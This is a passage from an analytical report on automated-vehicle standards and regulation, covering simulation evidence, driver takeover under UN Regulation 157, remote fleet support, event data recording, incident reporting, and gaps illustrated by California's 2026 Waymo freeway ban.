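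According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment added a requirement that manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. An assessor could then object if a company used the braking model from the example to support a claim about wet roads. The authority can also ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to Sidley.

GlobalAutoRegs reports two proposals from April 2026 on the authority's own checks. The European Commission suggested explaining that an assessor may run confirmatory tests virtually, within the toolchain's capabilities. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's toolchain, the check will repeat any error in it. SAE proposed wording under which an assessor could identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. That would address the incomplete catalogue, which improving the simulator cannot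 fix.

The accompanying guidance, which covers ways to assess simulation credibility, will be considered for adoption in March 2027. Other work has moved to the second phase of the UN programme. In October 2026 the European Commission gave the drafting group an overview of open points on credibility and testing, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The overview covers subjects that the first versions of the rules did not address and improvements that experts identified while writing the guidance. It also lists points that need more thought, including how to generate evidence and how to test whether that evidence suits the safety case, both of which are central to deciding when a simulated result counts.

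### More simulation or more road driving

Simulation has the advantage whenever the software changes, because a company can rerun 10,000 scenarios on the new version much faster than it can repeat its road driving. It also lets engineers study crashes without hurting anybody, whereas road testing exposes the public to the system's failures.

Road driving can reveal failures that nobody anticipated, whereas a simulator contains only what somebody thought to model. No one would have programmed the golf cart's network to mistake a printed car for a bed, and a simulator with idealised sensors would not have revealed the error.

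Real tests are not automatically better evidence than simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that experiments with small-scale model cars use real sensors and motors but do not by themselves show how a full-size car will behave.

It is sensible to use simulation to run large numbers of tests, and road and track tests to find new situations and check the simulator. It is still unclear how much an authority should trust simulated results for conditions with few or no measurements. Companies and regulators could settle this by comparing the safety that simulations predict with the safety that fleets achieve.

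Before launch, each manufacturer would file its predicted rates of minor collisions, near-misses and hard braking with the authority, broken down by road type and weather. Deaths are too rare to check predictions quickly. The EU regulation gives one death per 10 million hours as an indicative criterion, and a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving 5,000 hours a year, would meet it with an average of one death every two years. Minor collisions would allow a check much sooner. If a company's prediction of 10 per million km is right, it should have about 50 after 5 million km, and the count would usually fall between 36 and 64. A count of 80 would show that the prediction was too optimistic.

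Authorities could compare the prediction errors of companies that relied mostly on simulation with those of companies that drove more on roads. They would need a separate prediction for each major software version, because an update could otherwise explain any difference. Engineers could also recreate each recorded near-miss in the simulator and check whether the simulated car responds as the real one did, to help explain why a prediction failed.

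Part of the necessary reporting already exists. Ciuffo and colleagues describe in-service reports as a way to check the information that supported the approval. Their template for periodic reports has fields for the distance and hours driven and for many types of incident, but none for the rates that the manufacturer's simulations predicted. If the template included those rates, an authority could compare each company's predictions with what happened in service before deciding how far to rely on its simulations at the next approval.

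## On the road: takeover, remote support, data recording and fleets

An authority can compare a company's predictions with its results only if vehicles record the right events and the company reports them. The documents of 2016–2022 contain little on recording or reporting, and even less on the people who deal with an automated vehicle in service, such as the user who takes back the wheel, operations centre staff, and the police officer closing a road.

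### Taking back control

Souman, van Weperen and van Dam (2021) found in *An overview of standards and evaluation criteria to assess the interaction* that ISO's groups for vehicle ergonomics and automated driving had not taken on the subject of handing control back to a person. The ergonomics subcommittee dealt with vehicles in general, and the working group on automated driving did not explicitly consider the driver. The most specific rules Souman and colleagues found were in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping.

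Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the person in the driving seat is available. If that person leaves the seat or unbuckles for more than a second, the car asks them to take over. The car must also detect two signs of alertness, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, at least every 30 seconds. If the person fell asleep at 60 km/h and every step took the longest time allowed, the sequence would be as follows.

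| Time since the last signs of alertness | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | Warns the person | 500 m |
| 45 s | Asks the person to take over | 750 m |
| 49 s | Makes the warnings stronger | 817 m |
| 55 s | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre | 917 m |

The car keeps driving throughout, so a long wait is acceptable as long as the system is working. The ten seconds between the request and the manoeuvre matter more when the car is approaching something it cannot handle, because at 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in that time.

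In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers need to take back control from an automated car when nothing is urgent. In a simulator, 26 people took over when prompted, in one scenario while watching the road and in another while reading. The median time was about 4.6 seconds after watching and 6.1 seconds after reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Ten seconds was therefore enough for a typical driver who had been reading, but not for everyone. Reactions would probably have been faster in an emergency. Response times in the earlier studies they reviewed were typically two to three seconds, although some studies reported up to 15.

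These times measure only the first reaction, such as a movement of the steering wheel. Souman and colleagues point out that a driver who has reacted may not yet understand the traffic. Under Regulation 157, a slow reaction is less of a problem than a quick one made without looking, because the car will eventually stop if the driver is slow but will let a quick driver steer. The regulation therefore requires the car to check that a person who overrides it is attentive. Any one of three signs is enough: looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning the head mainly towards the driving task. A person who looks up from a film and turns the wheel could pass this check without having noticed a motorcyclist alongside.

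ISO published two technical reports on the subject in 2020. ISO/TR 21959-1 defines relevant driver states, including drowsiness, mind wandering and awareness of the situation. ISO/TR 21959-2 covers the design of takeover experiments, which can vary how urgent, predictable and complex the situation is. Researchers can measure whether people check their mirrors, how much the car wanders in its lane and how close it comes to a crash. Neither report sets a pass mark for these measures. Older limits on distraction do not help either, because they apply to people who are driving. American guidelines from 2010 recommend that in-car devices be usable with glances away from the road that average less than two seconds, whereas a Level 3 user may look away for minutes.

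Under the 2026 UN rules, a user must be "suitably engaged" before taking back control. An October 2026 proposal by Canada and others would clarify this condition. The user would have to be physically able to operate the controls, rather than having to touch the steering wheel. The proposal would also let the car accept glances at several places relevant to driving instead of only one.

GlobalAutoRegs summarises the sponsors' companion proposals for the handover. If the person was watching a film on the car's screen, the car would stop the film when the handover began, but could leave music playing. It would show a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and strengthen the warning if the person did not respond. As the person began to steer, the car would gradually reduce its own control, but could increase it again if the car became unstable. If the person was still not suitably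 engaged when the time ran out, the car would end the handover and move to a mitigated risk condition.

The proposals would fix the weakest point in Regulation 157 by requiring evidence that the person can drive, but they would set no minimum standard for how well the person responds. The UN group that will consider them meets for the first time on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

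### Where the car stops

ISO has since partly covered what happens when nobody takes over. ISO 23793-1 sets a framework for minimal risk manoeuvres in which the car stops in its lane or in a straight line. Part 2, which covers stopping on the hard shoulder, was still in development in June 2025, according to Connected Automated Driving.

Stopping can create a danger, for example if a car stops just beyond a bend and a lorry hits it. In July 2026 the UN drafting group removed provisions on choosing where to stop from its guidance on reporting failed manoeuvres. It agreed to return later to cases where the stopping place may have contributed to a collision. In September Britain added open questions about what an automated vehicle must still do after stopping, including what it should record and whether the feature should switch off.

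### Remote support

SAE's J3016 and ISO 21448 both deal with remote staff, but neither specifies how an operations centre should work. A British paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, sorts the many terms in use into four categories.

| Category | What the remote person does | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated features until someone lifts the order | Nobody, unless a person takes over |
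| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles | The system |
| Remote assistance | Gives the system information | The system |
| Remote driving | Performs the driving task | The remote person |

Suppose a driverless taxi stops in front of a flooded underpass. A fleet manager notices that it is not moving. A remote assistant tells the taxi that the road is closed, and it finds another route by itself. If it cannot find one, a remote driver could reverse it out. If several taxis had driven into the water, the company could use remote termination to disable the automated features across its fleet.

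Remote driving is the most demanding of the four because the remote driver constantly depends on the connection. If the video arrives half a second late, a vehicle moving at 30 km/h is already 4.2 metres ahead of where it appears on the screen.

ISO's principles for human remote support of automated systems apply to people who monitor or assist vehicles beyond their line of sight. They cover how staff hand over work to one another, what remote staff can perceive, and how to look after passengers. According to Connected Automated Driving, the document is limited to low-speed automated driving and does not cover remote drivers, training, licensing or fitness to work. A robotaxi company that uses motorways therefore has no ISO guidance written for its operations centre. The principles also don't prescribe a particular way of organising the work, so the company decides how many vehicles each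 person supports.

A fleet can have enough remote assistants for normal demand but too few when many vehicles need help at once. For example, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles might have 20 assistants. If each vehicle asks for help once every five hours and each request takes two minutes, about seven assistants are busy on average. Then a power cut switches off the traffic lights, and 300 vehicles ask for help within a minute. The assistants can handle ten requests a minute, so the last vehicle waits half an hour, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

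The British paper suggests first agreeing on definitions and adding them to the UN rules without new requirements. Governments could then consider how a system must perform when the remote support it expects does not arrive. That requirement would be more valuable than the definitions, because a vehicle that can clear a junction by itself depends less on how many remote assistants a company employs.

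### What vehicles record

After a crash, investigators need to know whether a person or the system was driving, and what the system detected. Conventional crash recorders, which UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) covers, were designed for cars with drivers and store data such as speed and braking from the seconds around an impact. UNECE, SAE and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) have each written a document on recording data during automated driving.

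| Document | What it covers | When the vehicle records | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3197 (2020) | A minimum set of data on how the system performed, in a common format | Around an event that passes a set threshold | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation 157 (2021) | Activation, takeover requests and minimal risk manoeuvres | Whenever one of these happens | Binding on parties that apply it |
| IEEE 1616.1 (2023) | Secure storage of event data at Levels 3 and 4, for reconstructing incidents and assessing the system | Around events | Voluntary |
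| UN Regulation 185 (2026) | Safety-relevant data, including images | Images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a triggering event | Binding on parties that apply it, once in force |

Regulation 157's record helps establish who was responsible for driving. It would show that a driver ignored a takeover request, but not that the car mistook a pedestrian for a signpost. The image requirement in the new rules, which GlobalAutoRegs traces to a correction of April 2026, makes that kind of error easier to identify. At 50 km/h, seven seconds of images cover the last 97 metres before the event. They should show a pedestrian stepping into the road, but may not go back far enough to show an earlier decision that put the car in the wrong lane.

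Draft guidance on the new rules also covers access to the data, which must be retrievable through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the vehicle or a remote server holds them. The person in the driving seat must be able to see on the vehicle's display when the feature was switched on and off, although data protection rules can restrict access to the exact times (GlobalAutoRegs summarises the text). The research organisation TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* describes work for Britain's transport department on specifying the data elements and justifying each one.

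In February 2026 the UN group on recorders deferred its decision on crash recorders for automated vehicles because their data might overlap with the new driving records. The same meeting left open whether storage must survive a fire, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). Separate groups are now taking over responsibility for the two kinds of recorder. Under a proposal from the Netherlands, the crash-recorder group would draft requirements for automated vehicles, coordinate with the group on automated driving systems, and look at data that survive a fire and recorders that respond to lighter impacts.

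### What companies report

Like the European Commission's 2022 regulation, the 2026 UN rules require manufacturers to report on vehicles in service. The reports must cover "critical" and "significant" occurrences. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance contains report templates and thresholds for deciding what counts as critical. Companies' reports can't be compared fairly without common thresholds, because a company that reports every hard stop would look worse than one that reports only injuries.

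In October 2026 the European Commission presented two kinds of safety indicator to the UN group. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators count events that tend to come before them, such as near misses and risky behaviour. Leading indicators give earlier warning because near misses are more common than crashes, but companies have more freedom in how they count near misses. The Commission also proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs).

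The United States already requires companies to report incidents involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew this programme for three years, with fewer requirements and a sharper focus on safety-critical information. Through these reports, the agency can learn about crashes involving driving systems it did not approve beforehand.

### Signals to other road users

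In May 2019 SAE published J3134, a recommended practice for a marker lamp that shows when an automated driving system is driving. The lamp could help pedestrians, who often look at the driver before crossing, and police officers, who may want to know whether a person holding a phone in a moving car is breaking the law. J3134 does not require anyone to fit the lamp.

UNECE is now developing a binding version. Its lighting working party received a first draft of a UN Regulation on marker lamps at its October 2026 session (GlobalAutoRegs). Japan's proposed technical requirements include front and rear lamps that shine continuously, dim at night, and go out on the side where the indicator is flashing. Japan cites surveys in four countries in which about 70% of respondents supported making automated driving visible from outside.

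The surveys show that people want the lamp, but they don't show that it makes roads safer. It would clearly help the police, since different rules may apply depending on whether the person is driving. Its effect on other drivers is less certain, since some might cut in more readily if they expect an automated car to brake.

ISO/PAS 23735:2025 covers a broader range of messages, giving ergonomic guidance on visual communication from automated vehicles to other road users. A display could, for example, indicate that a car is about to move off. Souman and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers had paid much less attention to what a vehicle communicates through its movement. Movement may matter more, because a car that slows early shows a pedestrian its intention without a display or any symbols to learn.

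### Who answers for a fleet

While a private owner maintains a car and decides whether it is fit to drive, a robotaxi needs a company to clean its sensors, check its tyres, control access and take it off the road if it is faulty. In 2019 the VDA, Germany's carmakers' association, called for companies that manage such fleets to be inspected and certified as suitable, and for requirements on parking, servicing, refuelling, access and fault handling. The 2025 inventory by Connected Automated Driving still lists both subjects as gaps.

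None of the four bodies has filled these gaps. ISO could have written a management standard for operators, as it has for many other industries. The UN rules place their duties on the manufacturer, and the EU regulation lets member states decide where vehicles may operate. An operator that buys approved robotaxis and neglects their sensors could therefore make a safe design dangerous without breaching the manufacturer's approval. The manufacturer might detect the problem through its monitoring, but it would need the operator's cooperation to fix it.

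Responsibility is also unclear when one company makes the vehicle and another the driving system. In October 2026 Britain presented initial ideas for approving a driving system separately, as authorities already do for tyres and lamps. A supplier could then avoid a full reassessment for every vehicle model. But a driving system's safety depends on the vehicle's brakes and sensor positions. The British paper also warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. It suggests sharing the requirements for safety management and validating the system in actual vehicles.

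### Emergency vehicles, roadworks and California's ban

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

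The documents that bear on the case are mostly voluntary or not yet in use.

| Document | How it bears on the case | Why it did not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Engineers should look for situations the system misjudges, before and after release | Voluntary, with no list of closures to handle |
| ISO 34502 | Scenario tests for limited-access highways | The company chooses the scenarios |
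| SAE consortium's practice on emergency crews (2020) | Prepares crews to deal with a driverless vehicle | Sets no test of how the vehicle responds to them |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 and its guidance | The system needs a strategy for obeying police and other road-safety agents | The United States has not put it into national law |
| American state guidelines | Cover emergency vehicles, manual traffic control and unusual road conditions | Advice to state authorities |

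Under ISO 21448, the failure would be attributed to a performance insufficiency if the cars' sensors or software did not recognise the closure, and to an insufficiency of specification if engineers had never specified what the cars should do when patrol cars hold back traffic. In either case, excluding closures from the operational design domain would not be enough, because the cars would still have to recognise them.

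The UN guidance comes closest to the patrol-car incident. Its examples of instructions from a road-safety agent include giving way, avoiding a specific road and not overtaking, and it covers instructions given by lights, sirens, signs or messages on a light bar (GlobalAutoRegs). Under a July 2026 clarification, a system can hand over to its fallback user or switch itself off so that someone else can comply (GlobalAutoRegs). For a robotaxi with no one in the driving seat, that could mean help from an operations centre or an officer driving it away.

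Even if the guidance had applied, an authority would have had to judge whether Waymo's strategy was good enough. The guidance contains no test in which patrol cars slow the traffic across all lanes. The UN group has put priority vehicles and road-safety agents on its list for the next round of amendments. NHTSA's planned voluntary guidance may also include chapters on emergency responders and work zones.

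California could act without any of these documents because driverless cars need the state's permission to operate. The case also shows the limits of basing such decisions on crash statistics. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. That supports a positive risk balance, but it does not justify driving round a police roadblock, where one error could kill a road worker. A reporting system that counts only crashes would also have missed the incident, because nothing collided.

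### Four lists of gaps

In June 2020, Canada's CSA Group, a standards organisation, identified construction zones as a difficulty for automated vehicles. Its report is one of several attempts to list gaps in the standards. Connected Automated Driving compares it with the VDA's 2019 list and a January 2021 ISO report, and adds its own recommendations from 2025.

| Gap | Named by | Still on the 2025 list? | Progress |
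|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of fleet operators | VDA | Yes | No standard listed |
| Recognition of emergency vehicles | VDA | Yes | Draft UN guidance |
| Comparison with human driving | VDA | Yes | UN benchmark of a careful driver, without figures |
| Ethical conduct in emergencies | VDA | Yes | No standard listed |
| Which roads suit which level of automation | CSA | Yes | ISO 34503 describes conditions but does not certify roads |
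| Construction zones and unusual objects | CSA | Not separately | No specific standard listed |
| Road signs and markings | CSA, ISO | Yes | No global standard |
| Digital maps | CSA, ISO | Yes | Not yet harmonised |
| Driver monitoring and takeover messages | ISO | Yes | Specification for Level 2 hands-free driving, 2023 |
| Messages to other road users | ISO | Yes | ISO guidance, 2025 |
| Minimal risk manoeuvres | ISO | Yes, for electric vehicles | ISO 23793-1 |
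| Assessment of perception | ISO | Yes | Lidar and radar tests in draft |
| Data storage | ISO | No | IEEE 1616.1 and UN requirements |

Only road signs and maps appear on more than one of the three earlier lists. Carmakers named the duties of other companies and questions of public acceptance. CSA consulted public transport agencies as well as industry, and concentrated on roads and communications. ISO named components and interfaces, which its committees know how to standardise.

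Standards bodies have worked on takeover longer than on the other topics in this section. ISO recommended requirements for the transition between driver and system in a 2017 report, but the subject was still unsettled in 2025. Committees made more progress on equipment they could describe, such as a data recorder or a sensor interface. A person's readiness to drive is harder to specify because it varies between people and from minute to minute.

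The 2025 list draws on the earlier lists, so a repeated entry is not independent evidence that a gap still matters. Some entries also look out of date. The same article gives the number of published standards as 341 at the beginning and "around 200" near the end, and it still lists external messages as a gap, although it describes the ISO guidance that partly fills it.

### Gaps that belong to traffic law

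Some of these subjects may not need a vehicle standard. Traffic law already determines who must hold a licence, who pays a fine and when drivers must obey the police. Since 2022, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the main international treaty on the subject, has treated its driver requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated system that complies with technical regulations and with national law on its operation. A company with an approved vehicle may therefore still need a separate legal basis for using it.

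The bodies divide their own work in a similar way. Under Regulation 157, national law determines what a person may do while the system drives, and ISO's principles do not cover the licensing of remote staff. In the United States, *Safe Testing and Deployment of Vehicles Equipped with ADS Guidelines*, from AAMVA, the association of state and provincial motor vehicle administrators, includes sections on obeying traffic laws, responding to emergency vehicles and system misuse.

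This works well for duties that a person or company can carry out. A legislator can limit the working hours of remote drivers or require a fleet operator to keep maintenance records, and an inspector can check both without examining any software. Local control also makes sense for road closures, because local police and road authorities decide how to mark them.

Traffic law is less useful when the vehicle lacks an ability. California's rules for human drivers are written for licensed people, who are expected to recognise an officer's hand signal. Applying the same rule to a driverless car makes someone liable for disobedience but does not show, before the car goes on the road, whether it can recognise the signal. Engineers need a set of signals to test, and the set must cover several countries if the car crosses borders. Each state can still set the legal duty to obey, but ISO or UNECE would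 be better placed to define the tests.
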